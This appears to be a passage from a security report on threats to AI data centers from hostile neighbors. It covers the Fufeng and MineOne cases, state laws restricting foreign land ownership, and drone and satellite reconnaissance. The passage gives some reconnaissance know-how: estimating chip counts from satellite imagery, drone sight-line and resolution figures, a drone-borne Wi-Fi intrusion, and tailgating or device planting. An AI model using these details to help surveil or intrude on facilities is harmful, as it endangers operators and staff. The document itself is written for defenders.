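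Fufeng disputes this. On September 23, 2026, more than three years after the vote, the company's lawyers demanded $8 million and threatened to sue, as Carmenaty (2026) reports in *Fufeng USA pursuing $8 million In damages from the city of Grand Forks*. They argue that the city had no legal basis for ending the agreement and that it violated the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress authority over interstate and foreign trade. The company puts its total losses at $20.7 million but is claiming only part of them. It set an October 14 deadline for an answer, and the mayor and the council president said the city wouldn't respond.

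Fufeng also argues that no federal entity considered the mill a security threat. That is hard to reconcile with Hunter's letter, since the Air Force is part of the federal government. Fufeng would have a stronger argument if it claimed only that the one body with the power to stop a foreign purchase on security grounds reviewed this one and made no finding of risk, and that the city then acted on a letter that described none. If the case reaches court, a judge may have to decide how much a city can rely on such a letter.

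### What became of the land

In 2023 the Treasury added the Grand Forks base to the 100-mile list. Friedman and colleagues had suggested in January that listing the base might let CFIUS review Fufeng's purchase after all, but the change applied only to new deals.

Fufeng still owned the site in May 2024, long after the Air Force had called its project a significant threat. Grand Forks Region EDC's brochure *Shovel Ready Site* (2024) lists Fufeng USA as the owner of 349 acres, offered at a dollar per square foot, or $15.2 million. The EDC was still calling the land the "Peony Site".

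Agristo, a Belgian company, then chose the land for a factory making frozen potato products. According to Dubensky (2025), in *Agristo Closer to Setting Up Its North American Operations in Grand Forks*, the company hoped in August 2025 to complete the purchase by the end of the month, and the city attorney said officials had used the Fufeng agreement as a baseline for the new one. Construction started that September, according to PotatoBusiness' *Agristo Marks Construction Milestone at Grand Forks Potato Processing Facility*, so the sale evidently went through. Agristo held its groundbreaking ceremony on July 7, 2026. It plans to invest more than $1 billion and create up to 350 jobs, according to Grand Forks Region EDC's *Agristo Breaks Ground on $1 Billion Grand Forks Potato Processing Facility*.

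For at least 15 months after the council vote, a Chinese company could have put a shed and an antenna on the land with much less help from the city than a mill would have needed. The city had stopped an industrial project, but it had no power to stop anything else. No public source suggests that the company did this.

### A bitcoin mine next to Microsoft

MineOne bought its land in June 2022, while the dispute over Fufeng was still growing. The site covered 12.06 acres at 635 Logistics Drive in Cheyenne, Wyoming, inside a 620-acre business park. The seller was the local economic development corporation, which keeps the right to match an offer when a buyer wants to resell, according to CoStar News.

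The ownership chain closely resembles the one in the worked example. Two Delaware LLCs belonged to a group headed by a British Virgin Islands company, and Chinese nationals owned most of that company. Neither MineOne nor the seller told CFIUS about the purchase.

The mining site was less than a mile from F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls Minuteman III nuclear missiles, and even closer to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon. Data Center Map's directory entry for the site, *CleanSpark Cheyenne 2*, lists the Microsoft building at 644 Logistics Drive, 0.34 miles away.

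In August 2022, two months after the sale and two months before MineOne broke ground, a Microsoft team that assesses national security threats sent CFIUS a report on the company's new neighbor. The team warned that the location could let the Chinese "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations", according to The Japan Times. CFIUS later said only that a public tip had led it to the deal. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* that the tip reportedly came from Microsoft, and calls this the first time CFIUS has publicly attributed its review of a specific unreported deal to a tip.

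A second warning came from a former business partner, Sean Murphy of the Cheyenne company Bison Blockchain, who told Wyoming lawmakers that about eight entities run by Chinese nationals had pushed his company out of the project soon after construction began. Bison sued them for $22 million in May 2023, as Jean (2024) reports in *Biden Orders Chinese-Owned Cryptocurrency Mine Near F. E. Warren To Shut Down*. Murphy knew the project from the inside, but he also had money at stake.

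### What the mine could have collected

Bitcoin mining computers race to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward. Their chips can do almost nothing else, so they would be useless for listening, but other equipment at the site could have posed a risk. Murphy estimated that the facility could run 10,000 to 15,000 machines. A receiver hidden among them would have power, a network connection and plenty of electrical noise to mask it, though the same noise would make faint signals harder to pick up.

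The missile base would have been easier to spy on. A listener one mile away receives a signal 144 times stronger than one 12 miles away, where Fufeng's mill would have stood. A camera with a 10-centimeter lens could resolve details of about one centimeter from a mile away in still air, enough to identify vehicles leaving the gate and record when they left.

The mine was somewhat closer to the Microsoft building than the parcel in the worked example is to the campus fence, near enough to pick up Wi-Fi but much too far for the laboratory attacks on chip emissions. Fiber may have been the more realistic concern, because both sites had addresses on Logistics Drive and buildings on one road often share a utility corridor. No public document shows whether Microsoft's cables ran past MineOne's lot or whether anyone checked.

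### The order of May 13, 2024

CFIUS can settle a case by attaching conditions, but only if they are effective and the government can verify and monitor them. According to U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024), CFIUS had ruled out any such agreement with MineOne. The statement describes no offer from the company, so it is unclear how far any talks went. One practical obstacle may have been that an inspector would have had to confirm that none of thousands of foreign machines held anything extra, and repeat the check whenever the company replaced some.

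The Treasury also hinted that MineOne had been difficult, though it did not directly accuse the company of anything. It said in its statement that parties are sometimes "unwilling or unable" to accept conditions in time, and that their conduct can affect the outcome. Paul Rosen, the assistant secretary in charge, said CFIUS expects "complete, accurate, and timely information".

President Biden's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024), rests on the land's proximity to a strategic missile base and on the specialized mining equipment, some of it foreign-made, which Biden considered potentially capable of helping with surveillance. He didn't find that MineOne had spied, and the evidence he relied on remains unpublished.

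Under the order, MineOne had to stay off the property immediately, except to carry out the order, and certify every week that it was complying. It had 90 days, until August 11, to remove its equipment and everything it had built, including anything underground, and 120 days, until September 10, to sell the land. CFIUS could inspect the company's premises, books and computers, extend the deadlines, and object to any buyer within ten business days. In reviewing a buyer, CFIUS could consider, among other things, whether the buyer was American and whether it had close ties to MineOne.

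Stripping the site makes sense if the government feared a concealed device, because a device could keep working after a sale. Morrison Foerster reads the demand similarly. MineOne agreed on May 8 to sell to CleanSpark, an American bitcoin company, but Biden still issued the order five days later, which suggests that the government was as concerned about the equipment as about the owner.

### The next owner

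CleanSpark said it hadn't known the order was coming. It had originally agreed to buy two Cheyenne sites for $18.75 million, plus up to $13.75 million more depending on later events. After the order, CleanSpark and MineOne split the deal in two. According to CleanSpark's *Form 8-K* (2024), a securities filing, CleanSpark would pay $11.25 million for each site with no later payments, and the sale of the land beside the base depended on CFIUS's approval. The purchase left out MineOne's buildings and equipment.

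Betsey Hale, chief executive of the local development corporation, had planned to recommend that the corporation use its right to buy back the site near the base, but CleanSpark bought it instead. CleanSpark first completed its purchase of the other, 30-megawatt site, as The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Acquires 75MW Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2024) reported in August. On September 17, a week after the order's original sale deadline, it announced that it had acquired the site near the base with CFIUS's approval, according to Jean's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024).

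The land is therefore still meant for bitcoin mining. CleanSpark's chief executive told Wyoming lawmakers that he expected to hire about 40 people across the two sites, run the sites around the clock and spend at least $100 million on servers. Before the sale closed, CleanSpark had said it would use foreign-made mining machines it had already ordered, though apparently not MineOne's. If it did, similar equipment now sits on the same land, a mile from the missiles, under an American owner. Ownership, then, probably mattered more to CFIUS than Morrison Foerster's reading suggests, or at least the committee was willing to trust an American company with hardware similar to what it wouldn't let MineOne keep there.

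### Chinese-owned mines elsewhere, and the reply

MineOne was one of many Chinese cryptocurrency miners in the United States. They moved there in large numbers after China banned cryptocurrency in 2021. Anita Nikolich, a researcher at the analysis firm Inca Digital, told Schwartz (2024) for *Move over, TikTok* that Chinese companies owned about a third of American mining infrastructure by early 2024. A New York Times investigation in October 2023 traced some of the companies to the Chinese government and found others whose ownership structures hid any such link.

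Nikolich worried mainly about the power grid. Mines use a lot of electricity, and many have contracts to cut their use and sell power back when demand is high. An owner who controlled enough of them could switch them all on or off at a bad moment. One mine couldn't do much. MineOne's site had 45 megawatts available, about 1 percent of the 3,800 megawatts of data center load that dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia in July 2026. A third of the industry acting together would be more serious, but Nikolich was describing a risk and did not report that this had happened.

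After the Times article, bitcoin investor Nic Carter wrote that it was more likely that rival data center companies wanted to "cast aspersions" than that China was secretly spying with mining chips. Microsoft did have its own interests in Cheyenne. A bitcoin mine doesn't sell cloud services, but it competes with data centers for electricity and land, and few companies would want Chinese-owned machinery near a building that serves the Pentagon.

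Microsoft could still be right despite its interest in the case. It sent its concerns to CFIUS, a federal committee that has its own sources and that took the case to the president. Carter's argument is a good reason to treat the August 2022 report as a lead that needed checking, and CFIUS did check it. His argument is stronger against claims about Chinese-owned mines in general, many of which are nowhere near a base or a sensitive building. He is also right that mining chips are poor spying tools, although Biden's order was about equipment on the site more broadly.

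### The two cases side by side

| | Fufeng | MineOne |
|---|---|---|
| Land | About 370 acres | 12.06 acres |
| Distance from the base | About 12 miles | Less than 1 mile |
| Base on the CFIUS list at the time | No | Yes, with a one-mile reach |
| Who raised the alarm | An Air Force officer, residents, three senators, the governor | Microsoft and a former business partner |
| Time to a decision | About 15 months from the announcement to the council vote | About 21 months from Microsoft's report to the order |
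| Who stopped it | The city, by canceling its agreement | The president |
| State of the project by then | Not built | Built and running |
| Public proof of spying | None | None |

The federal process was slower in the MineOne case, where it had jurisdiction. Microsoft reported MineOne before construction began, yet MineOne finished the facility in 2023 and ran it until the order. If the owners had intended to spy, they would have had many months to do it less than a mile from nuclear missiles. The Grand Forks project needed roads, utilities and permits from the city, so opponents could delay it before anything was built.

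Public attention also didn't match how much someone could have collected from each site. Fufeng drew attention from senators, a governor and more than 50 Republican members of Congress, who signed a letter against it, although its land was 12 miles from the base. The mine was a far better position for watching a base, but it got much less public attention until the Times wrote about it more than a year after the purchase. Biden's order was only the eighth time a president had prohibited a foreign deal after a CFIUS review, and seven of the eight involved a buyer with ties to China.

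### What an operator can learn from Cheyenne

The government forced MineOne to leave its site because of the nearby missile base. Microsoft had complained about its Chinese-owned neighbor, but neither Biden's findings nor the Treasury's statement mentions Microsoft or its data center, which was 0.34 miles away and handling work for the Pentagon. The case therefore doesn't show that the government will remove a Chinese-owned neighbor to protect a data center.

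Morrison Foerster calculates that CFIUS probably couldn't have reviewed the purchase if MineOne's land had been one mile farther from the base. Warren was not one of the bases around which CFIUS could review purchases within 100 miles. The rules also cover large areas of Wyoming around the missile fields, but not this site. In that case, CFIUS couldn't have acted on Microsoft's report, even though the owners, the machines and the neighboring data center would have been the same.

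An operator near a listed base should still report to CFIUS as quickly as Microsoft did. The report should begin with the name of the base and its distance from the neighbor's land, then describe what someone could see or what signals they could receive from that land. A complaint that the neighbor is Chinese and close to valuable computers gives the committee no basis for jurisdiction. The operator should also expect a long wait and protect its cables and radios in the meantime.

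Where no military base helps, the landowners and local authorities matter more. In Cheyenne, the best chance to prevent the problem came before the sale, when the development corporation could have asked who owned the LLC. An operator buying into a business park can ask for a contract that requires this check and notice of new buyers. A city can refuse permits and utility connections, as Grand Forks did, but that works best against large projects. A buyer who wants only a barn overlooking the data center's fence may need neither. A city that refuses them may face a claim like Fufeng's, so its lawyers will probably want better evidence than the Air Force gave Grand Forks.

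The worked example combines MineOne's ownership structure with Fufeng's distance from a base. If the base 12 miles away is on the 100-mile list, the developer can report the LLC and hope to get a decision sooner than Microsoft did. If the base has only a one-mile reach, the developer is roughly where Grand Forks was after CFIUS declined, and would have to ask the county which permits the LLC needs or offer to buy the parcel.

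## State laws on land purchases by foreign adversaries

Federal review doesn't cover most land purchases beside a private AI campus, but state law sometimes does. The LLC in the worked example could legally own its parcel in Nevada, but in Florida the people behind it could face a felony charge for buying the land.

The number of states that restrict foreign ownership of land depends on which land a count includes. *Foreign Ownership of Agricultural Land*, a National Agricultural Law Center guide last updated on June 26, 2026, counts about 29 states that restrict foreign ownership of private farmland. In July the center's director listed 18 states without restrictions, which would leave 32 with them (Hightower, 2026, *Major changes to federal foreign ownership reporting loom*). The difference is Alaska, Hawaii and Maryland, which appear on neither list. *Increasing Regulation on Foreign Ownership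 of United States Real Estate* (2026), a review by the law firm Mintz, counts about 36 states at the end of 2025, but it also includes laws on natural resources and infrastructure. All of these counts are at least double the 14 states that restricted farmland in 2022.

The 18 states without restrictions include Oregon, Nevada and Illinois, which all have large clusters of data centers.

### Four designs

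Most state laws use one or more of four designs, and each treats a parcel beside an AI campus differently.

| Design | Example | Would it cover a parcel beside an AI campus? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland ban | Virginia | Only if the parcel is agricultural |
| Buffer zone around bases or infrastructure | Missouri, for farmland near military sites | Only if a protected site is close enough |
| Ban on all real property | Texas; Indiana since July 2026 | Yes, if the buyer is on the wrong side of the law |
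| Duty to register or sell | Florida (register); Arkansas (sell) | Yes, sometimes including land bought years ago |

States have been moving toward statewide bans. According to Indiana Senate Republicans' *Protecting Indiana from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), Indiana banned foreign adversaries from buying land next to military installations in 2023. In 2024 it extended the ban to all farmland and to land within ten miles of an installation, and the ban now covers the whole state.

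The laws also differ on which countries and buyers they cover. Virginia uses the US Commerce Department's list of countries, while Indiana has its own list, which the governor can add to. North Dakota passed a law in 2023 that bars governments and businesses from adversary countries but not individuals. Utah used to bar a company only if restricted foreign entities owned at least 51 percent of it. This year it lowered the threshold to 25 percent, according to the Better Utah Institute.

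### Florida's ten-mile ring

Under Florida's Senate Bill 264, passed in May 2023, buyers from China can't buy land anywhere in the state. Buyers from Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro can't buy land within ten miles of a military installation or "critical infrastructure facility".

The law applies to people domiciled in these countries, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents, and to companies that such people control. Florida law defines domicile as the place where someone lives and intends to stay indefinitely, so it can differ from both nationality and visa status. Someone domiciled in China who holds a non-tourist visa or has asylum may buy one home on up to two acres, if it is more than five miles from any military installation. Companies can't use this exception.

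A Chinese buyer who breaks Florida's law commits a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, and anyone who knowingly sells to such a buyer commits a misdemeanor. Restricted buyers who already owned land when the law took effect may keep it but must register it with the state. Every buyer of Florida real estate, American or foreign, must sign an affidavit that the purchase complies with the law.

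Florida's law doesn't count data centers as critical infrastructure. Its list, reproduced in the federal appeals court opinion *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Luck, 2025), includes refineries, chemical plants, power plants, water treatment plants, telephone switching offices, airports and seaports, if they have fences, barriers or guards. Land purchases would probably still be restricted within ten miles of a gigawatt campus that has its own fenced power plant, because of the plant.

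Florida's definition of a base is much broader than the federal one. Any Defense Department site of at least ten contiguous acres counts, whether or not the Treasury has listed it. Florida's restrictions would therefore still apply to land around a base that CFIUS's rules did not cover, just as those rules did not cover Grand Forks in 2022.

### Texas, from a wind farm to a statewide ban

The Texas laws grew out of land purchases by Sun Guangxin, a Chinese billionaire who started buying land in Val Verde County in 2015. He acquired about 7 percent of the county, and his land was 30 miles from Laughlin Air Force Base, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Finally Took China Seriously in 2025*. His company planned to build a wind farm there, and critics warned that it would enable Chinese surveillance.

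Over flat terrain, the radio horizon formula gives an antenna on a 110-meter turbine tower a line of sight of about 49 km to a radio two meters off the ground. At thirty miles (about 48 km), an antenna on one of the turbines could therefore have barely reached the base's ground radios, but one on an ordinary barn could not. Listening to the base's aircraft would not require Sun's land or turbines.

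In 2021 the Texas legislature unanimously passed the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act. It bars businesses and public bodies in the state from signing contracts that give companies controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia direct or remote access to critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. The act targeted the wind farm's grid connection and did not affect Sun's ownership of the land. It doesn't name data centers, although one might qualify as communications infrastructure. Even then, the act would govern only the campus's own contracts, such as those for remote maintenance, and would not cover a hostile neighbor that had no contract with the campus.

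Texas Senate Bill 17, in force since September 1, 2025, bars buyers tied to "designated countries", currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, from acquiring most real estate in the state, including through leases of a year or more. The list follows the US intelligence director's threat assessments, and the governor can add to it. The ban covers people domiciled in those countries, some of their other citizens and political leaders, and companies that barred people own or control. The state attorney general investigates, and a court can order a sale. A company that knowingly breaks the law also faces a civil penalty of the greater of $250,000 or half the property's market value.

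Data centers get no special protection under Senate Bill 17, and they don't need any, because the ban applies across the state.

### Arkansas and the Syngenta order

Arkansas went further than Florida and Texas by making some existing owners sell. Act 636 of 2023 restricts land ownership by parties from hostile countries and by businesses they own at least half of. The law doesn't exempt earlier purchases, and an owner who doesn't sell can lose the land through foreclosure, according to Iowa PBS's *New laws restrict foreign ownership of U.S. soil*.

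In October 2023 Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin ordered a subsidiary of the seed company Syngenta, which ultimately belongs to a Chinese state-owned company, to sell about 160 acres. He based the order on that ownership, not on anything that had happened on the land. This was the first time a state had enforced one of the new laws. The subsidiary had owned the land since 1988, before the Chinese company bought Syngenta in 2017. Syngenta called the order shortsighted and said that nobody in China had directed its land purchases.

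Act 636 doesn't treat data centers as infrastructure to protect. A second law, Act 174 of 2024, doesn't let businesses controlled from hostile countries own cryptocurrency mines, which are one type of data center.

Florida took a similar approach in 2026 with Senate Bill 484, which covers large data centers and took effect on July 1. It prohibits electric utilities from knowingly serving large facilities that countries of concern own or control, according to the Florida Senate's summary. The Arkansas and Florida laws both target foreign-owned data centers, but neither protects American-owned ones from threats on neighboring land.

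### Who has been allowed to sue

Opponents have sued over the laws in Florida, Arkansas and Texas. In the Florida and Texas cases, courts have mostly ruled on whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue and have said little about whether a state may ban Chinese buyers.

Four Chinese citizens and a real estate broker challenged Florida's Senate Bill 264. In February 2024, an appeals panel temporarily blocked the state from applying the law to two of them. On November 4, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit ruled 2–1 that none of the plaintiffs had standing to challenge the purchase ban. Three of the Chinese citizens had lived in Florida for years and hoped to stay, so the court held that they weren't domiciled in China and the ban didn't apply to them. The fourth, a student, arguably was domiciled in China, but she already owned her home and had no definite plan to buy another.

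The plaintiffs lost their case but learned that three of them could buy property. The ACLU, which represented them, emphasizes this point on its page *Shen v. Simpson*.

The Texas case had the same result. In *Wang v. Paxton*, decided on December 11, 2025, the Fifth Circuit held that Peng Wang, a Chinese citizen who has lived in Texas for 16 years, wasn't domiciled in China. It also held that he faced no real threat of prosecution, since the attorney general had repeatedly told the court that the law didn't apply to him. The court rejected the argument that Wang's student visa would eventually force him to return to China, because the visa would require him to leave the United States but he could go to any country (Oldham 2025).

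In a second Texas suit, *Huang v. Paxton*, a judge dismissed two of the three plaintiffs in November 2025 because they didn't live in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Survives Another Challenge* (2025). He postponed ruling on the third, a Chinese student, until the Fifth Circuit decided *Wang*, and the suit was still pending when that decision came.

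The ban therefore doesn't cover Chinese citizens settled in Texas, and at least some Chinese citizens abroad can't challenge it. The most likely plaintiff now is probably a company whose owners are domiciled in China and that has a signed contract for Texas land, much like the LLC in the worked example.

### What the courts have said about the laws themselves

The Eleventh Circuit considered the merits of Florida's registration and affidavit rules because at least one plaintiff had standing to challenge each. It found only that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win, so the ruling was not a final judgment.

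On equal protection, the Eleventh Circuit relied on *Terrace v. Thompson*, a 1923 Supreme Court decision. That decision upheld a Washington State law that in practice stopped Asian immigrants from owning land, since federal law then barred them from citizenship. The Supreme Court has moved away from that reasoning in other areas but has never overruled the decision, and the Eleventh Circuit considered itself bound by it. The Eleventh Circuit also held that Florida needed only a rational basis for the registration rule because the state exempts permanent residents.

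The plaintiffs argued that Chinese domicile was a stand-in for Chinese origin, but they gave the trial court no evidence of how closely the two match. They offered United Nations statistics on appeal, which was too late, but plaintiffs in a later case could present such evidence at trial.

The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to sell or rent a home because of national origin. The court found that requiring people to register land or sign a form is not a refusal to sell or rent. That reasoning wouldn't protect the purchase ban, which does stop sales.

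Pre-emption is the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The plaintiffs argued that Florida's law conflicted with Congress's decision to have CFIUS review foreign land deals case by case. The court rejected this argument for the two rules before it, since registration doesn't block any sale and could give CFIUS useful information. Judge Charles Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had exempted purchases of single homes from CFIUS review while Florida bans many of them. He called the law part of a revival of the "alien land laws" of the early 20th century.

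The federal trial court for the Eastern District of Arkansas has accepted the pre-emption argument against an ownership ban. Jones Eagle, which the National Agricultural Law Center describes as a data center business that mines cryptocurrency, sued after the attorney general announced an investigation into its possible ties to China. Its owner is a naturalized US citizen born in China. On December 9, 2024, in *Jones Eagle v. Ward*, the court blocked the state from enforcing Acts 636 and 174 against the company while the case continues. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the court found that the Arkansas bans clash with Congress's "cautious, transaction-specific approach" to foreign investment.

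The Florida ruling concerned paperwork and the Arkansas ruling concerned ownership, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Eighth Circuit heard Arkansas's appeal on January 14, 2026, according to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership* (2026), and appears not to have ruled yet. It could be the first appeals court to decide whether CFIUS law pre-empts a state ban. Representative Moolenaar's bill to expand CFIUS's powers would also protect state land laws, which could weaken the pre-emption argument.

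### Security benefits and the burden on residents

State bans fill the gap that federal review leaves around private campuses. They also apply before the sale, and the threat of prosecution gives sellers a reason to ask who the buyer is. Supporters in Texas cite the federal government's annual threat assessments, according to Texas Public Radio (2025).

Critics answer that the laws punish people for where they come from. The Committee of 100 (2026), an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, accepts that purchases near bases and critical infrastructure raise genuine questions. But it found that 85 percent of the laws passed so far in 2026 restrict individuals who aren't US citizens, up from 37 percent in 2023. The 2026 figure probably covers few laws, since the National Agricultural Law Center lists only 11 bills enacted by late June. *Civil Rights Groups File Amicus Brief in 8th Circuit*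 (Cuison-Villazor and Goshorn, 2025) describes a coalition of scholars and nonprofits making the same objection to the Arkansas laws.

In the Florida case, a broker testified that two mortgage lenders refused a Chinese buyer because they had stopped lending to any Chinese citizen. The ban didn't apply to him, since he had signed his contract in 2019. The broker expected to lose a quarter of its business, though it had an interest in saying so. Judge Wilson noted that Florida couldn't tell the court how much of the state lies more than five miles from a military installation, so a family trying to use the home exception would have to work out for itself which land is far enough away. The Regulatory Review's *Legal Battle Looms Over Texas Property Restrictions* reports that some foreign companies have halted business ventures in Texas because the law's scope is unclear.

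The evidence that these laws improve security is weaker. Florida told the court that Chinese investors and the Chinese government owned nearly 580,000 acres of US farmland at the end of 2021. USDA's total for that year was about 384,000 acres, and Florida had counted a subtotal of about 194,000 acres twice. The error made no legal difference, because under the rational basis test a court asks only whether a legislature could reasonably have had security concerns. Florida also cited Chinese espionage in general, but the court's opinion mentions no case of anyone spying from land in Florida.

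Changes in acreage are also weak evidence of the laws' effects. Foreign holdings in Arkansas fell by 64,331 acres in 2024, the second-largest drop in the country. The largest drop, 181,066 acres, was in North Carolina, which has no restrictions. These totals cover all foreign owners, most of them from friendly countries.

A successful ban would leave little evidence that it worked, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the laws are useless. Their design is a better reason for doubt. A foreign intelligence service could buy land through an American citizen, or through someone on a work visa who plans to stay, and neither purchase would appear to break the Florida ban. A business that openly belongs to Chinese owners is easier to catch and makes poorer cover. The Florida plaintiffs argued that the legislature could have limited the law to foreign powers and their agents. Arizona's 2026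 law, *Senate Bill 1683*, applies to adversary nations and their agents, although how narrow that is depends on who counts as an agent.

### The LLC under Florida and Texas law

If the campus in the worked example were in Florida, the legality of the LLC's purchase would depend mainly on where its owners are domiciled. If they live in Shanghai, the purchase would be illegal however far the campus is from the base. Owning the LLC through a British Virgin Islands company wouldn't change this, because the ban covers indirect ownership. If they live in Orlando on work visas and intend to stay, the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning suggests that the ban wouldn't apply.

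If the owners were Russians living in Moscow, the purchase would be legal for now, because the parcel is 12 miles from the base, outside its 10-mile ring, and the campus isn't on the infrastructure list. But the parcel is only half a mile from the campus. If the developer built a power plant there before the LLC bought the parcel, the parcel would fall within the plant's ring and the purchase would be illegal.

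In Texas, distance doesn't matter. The LLC bought its parcel after September 1, 2025, so the ban applies if people domiciled in China own most of the LLC, even through another company. Owners who have settled in Houston would probably be in Wang's position. The answer is less clear for Chinese citizens living in a third country, such as Singapore, and would depend on the provisions covering certain citizens of designated countries.

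States, like developers, have difficulty finding out who is behind an LLC, and they can't tell a false affidavit from a true one just by reading it. A developer can report what it knows to the attorney general, who has investigative powers the developer lacks. Some states also let residents sue to enforce their farmland laws, so a local landowner might be able to bring the case. Either way, the useful evidence is where the LLC's owners live and where they plan to stay.

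## Drone flights and trespassing near the site

State and federal land laws don't cover someone who drives to the edge of an AI campus, flies a drone and leaves. A land purchase leaves a deed, but a drone flight may leave no record beyond what a guard remembers seeing. Anyone can already learn a great deal about a large campus from satellites and public files, which limits what a flight can add.

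### What satellites and permits already show

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power and chip count of large AI data centers mostly from public sources. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts count the cooling units in satellite pictures and the fans on each one, then calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Air quality permits list backup generators, and the applications often include blueprints.

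The same method works on the one-gigawatt campus in the worked example. Dividing its power by 1.2 to 1.4 to remove cooling and other overhead leaves 714 to 833 megawatts for computing equipment. A recent Nvidia chip draws about 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and the network. The campus would hold roughly 340,000 to 400,000 of these chips. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Its analysts once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

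Satellite pictures also show fences, entrances, roads and vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Satellites can detect heat too. SatVu (2025), a satellite company, published a thermal image of a bitcoin data center in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 meters. A SatVu executive told the space news outlet Payload that such images can show when a data center's cooling switches on.

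### What a drone or a person at the fence adds

A drone mostly adds detail and timing. In the worked example, a six-meter earth bank along the campus fence blocks the view of a camera on the ground half a mile (805 meters) away, but a drone hovering above the camera at 400 feet (122 meters), the usual legal ceiling, can see over it. The drone's line of sight over the top of the bank drops by (122 − 6) ÷ 805, or about 14 centimeters per meter, and reaches the ground some 42 meters behind the bank. Everything farther in is visible unless a building blocks it.

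From there, a drone with a lens two centimeters wide could resolve details of about three centimeters, compared with roughly 30 centimeters in the sharpest commercial satellite images. That is enough to follow a guard's patrol and tell condensers from cooling towers. A few flights at different hours would show when shifts change and deliveries arrive.

A drone can also carry a radio close to an access point, where it would receive a much stronger signal than a receiver on the half-mile parcel, with no trees in the way. In 2022 the security researcher Greg Linares described an attack on an American financial firm in which someone landed two drones carrying Wi-Fi hacking equipment on the firm's roof. The attackers used a stolen employee login to reach an internal web page. Digitalisation World's opinion article *Drones and datacenters* gives a similar account. Linares didn't name the firm,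 so the story is hard to check, but the technique is plausible and inspecting the roof takes little effort.

A trespasser on foot sees less than a drone but can follow a badge holder through a door, leave a device in a cable vault or chat with a contractor at the gate. Someone who only shakes the fence can time how long the guards take to arrive.

### Who has flown at AI data centers

The best-documented drone flights at American AI data centers in 2026 were by journalists and a market-data firm. Early in the year Evan Simon, a reporter at the environmental news outlet Floodlight, used a thermal camera to show that xAI was running gas turbines without permits at a plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Simon had a drone license and checked the airspace maps, according to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*. He couldn't fly high enough from a nearby park to see over the trees, so a resident across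 the street let him use her backyard. Three experts helped him confirm that at least 15 turbines were running. A search of property deeds would not have flagged him, because he needed only a neighbor's permission to fly from her land.

SynMax, which sells data to energy traders and investors, flew a thermal drone at a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, on March 9, June 3 and June 25. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reports that the second flight found no heat where many listings showed 100 megawatts in operation. On the third flight, 25 of 62 generators were hot, from which the company's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) inferred that 35 to 50 megawatts of generation was running. Floodlight also filmed the generators in August for *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*. State regulators later fined the site's operator $1.07 million over the generators, according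 to Simon's *How a drone investigation uncovered pollution violations* (2026).

An observer on the ground could not tell repeated thermal flights like these from reconnaissance. SynMax also lets clients commission flights over sites they choose, so a foreign intelligence service might be able to buy images through a front company. There is no public evidence that one has done so.

Public records may omit some hostile drone flights near data centers. The Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) notes that very few incidents have become public, though some of the institute's members have raised concerns. Nuclear plants, which must report suspicious activity to a regulator, recorded dozens of unexplained drones between February 2024 and March 2026, according to Slashdot's *Dozens of Unexplained Drones Have Buzzed America's Nuclear Plants Since 2024* (2026). Data centers have no comparable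 regulator. In its proposal for new flight restrictions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) says that no government-wide database of drone incidents exists. It also describes an apparent sabotage attempt in July 2020, when officials recovered a drone trailing thick copper wire near a Pennsylvania substation. Data center campuses have their own substations. Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 caused temporary outages.

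### The cases at military sites

Unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Air Force moved some of its F-22 fighters elsewhere. Officials haven't publicly identified the pilots, so the case shows that someone could fly drones there repeatedly without being caught, but not who did it or why.

A few weeks later and a few miles away, Fengyun Shi, a Chinese graduate student at the University of Minnesota, got his drone stuck in a tree in Newport News, near a shipyard that builds nuclear submarines. A resident became suspicious and called the police. Shi left without the drone, and the FBI found pictures of Navy ships on its memory card. Agents arrested him in California as he was about to fly to China. He was charged with six misdemeanors under an Espionage Act provision on photographing defense installations.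 He pleaded guilty to two and received six months in prison. Prosecutors didn't show that a government had sent him, and no public evidence connects him to the Langley flights.

Yinpiao Zhou, a Chinese citizen with a US green card, flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California for about an hour on November 30, 2024. Sensors on the base detected it, and guards found Zhou in a nearby park with the drone under his jacket. According to the FBI, he had searched online for the base's drone rules and discussed modifying the drone to fly higher. He pleaded guilty to violating national defense airspace and was sentenced to four months in prison. The evidence suggests he knew he was breaking a rule, but it doesn't show that he was spying for China.

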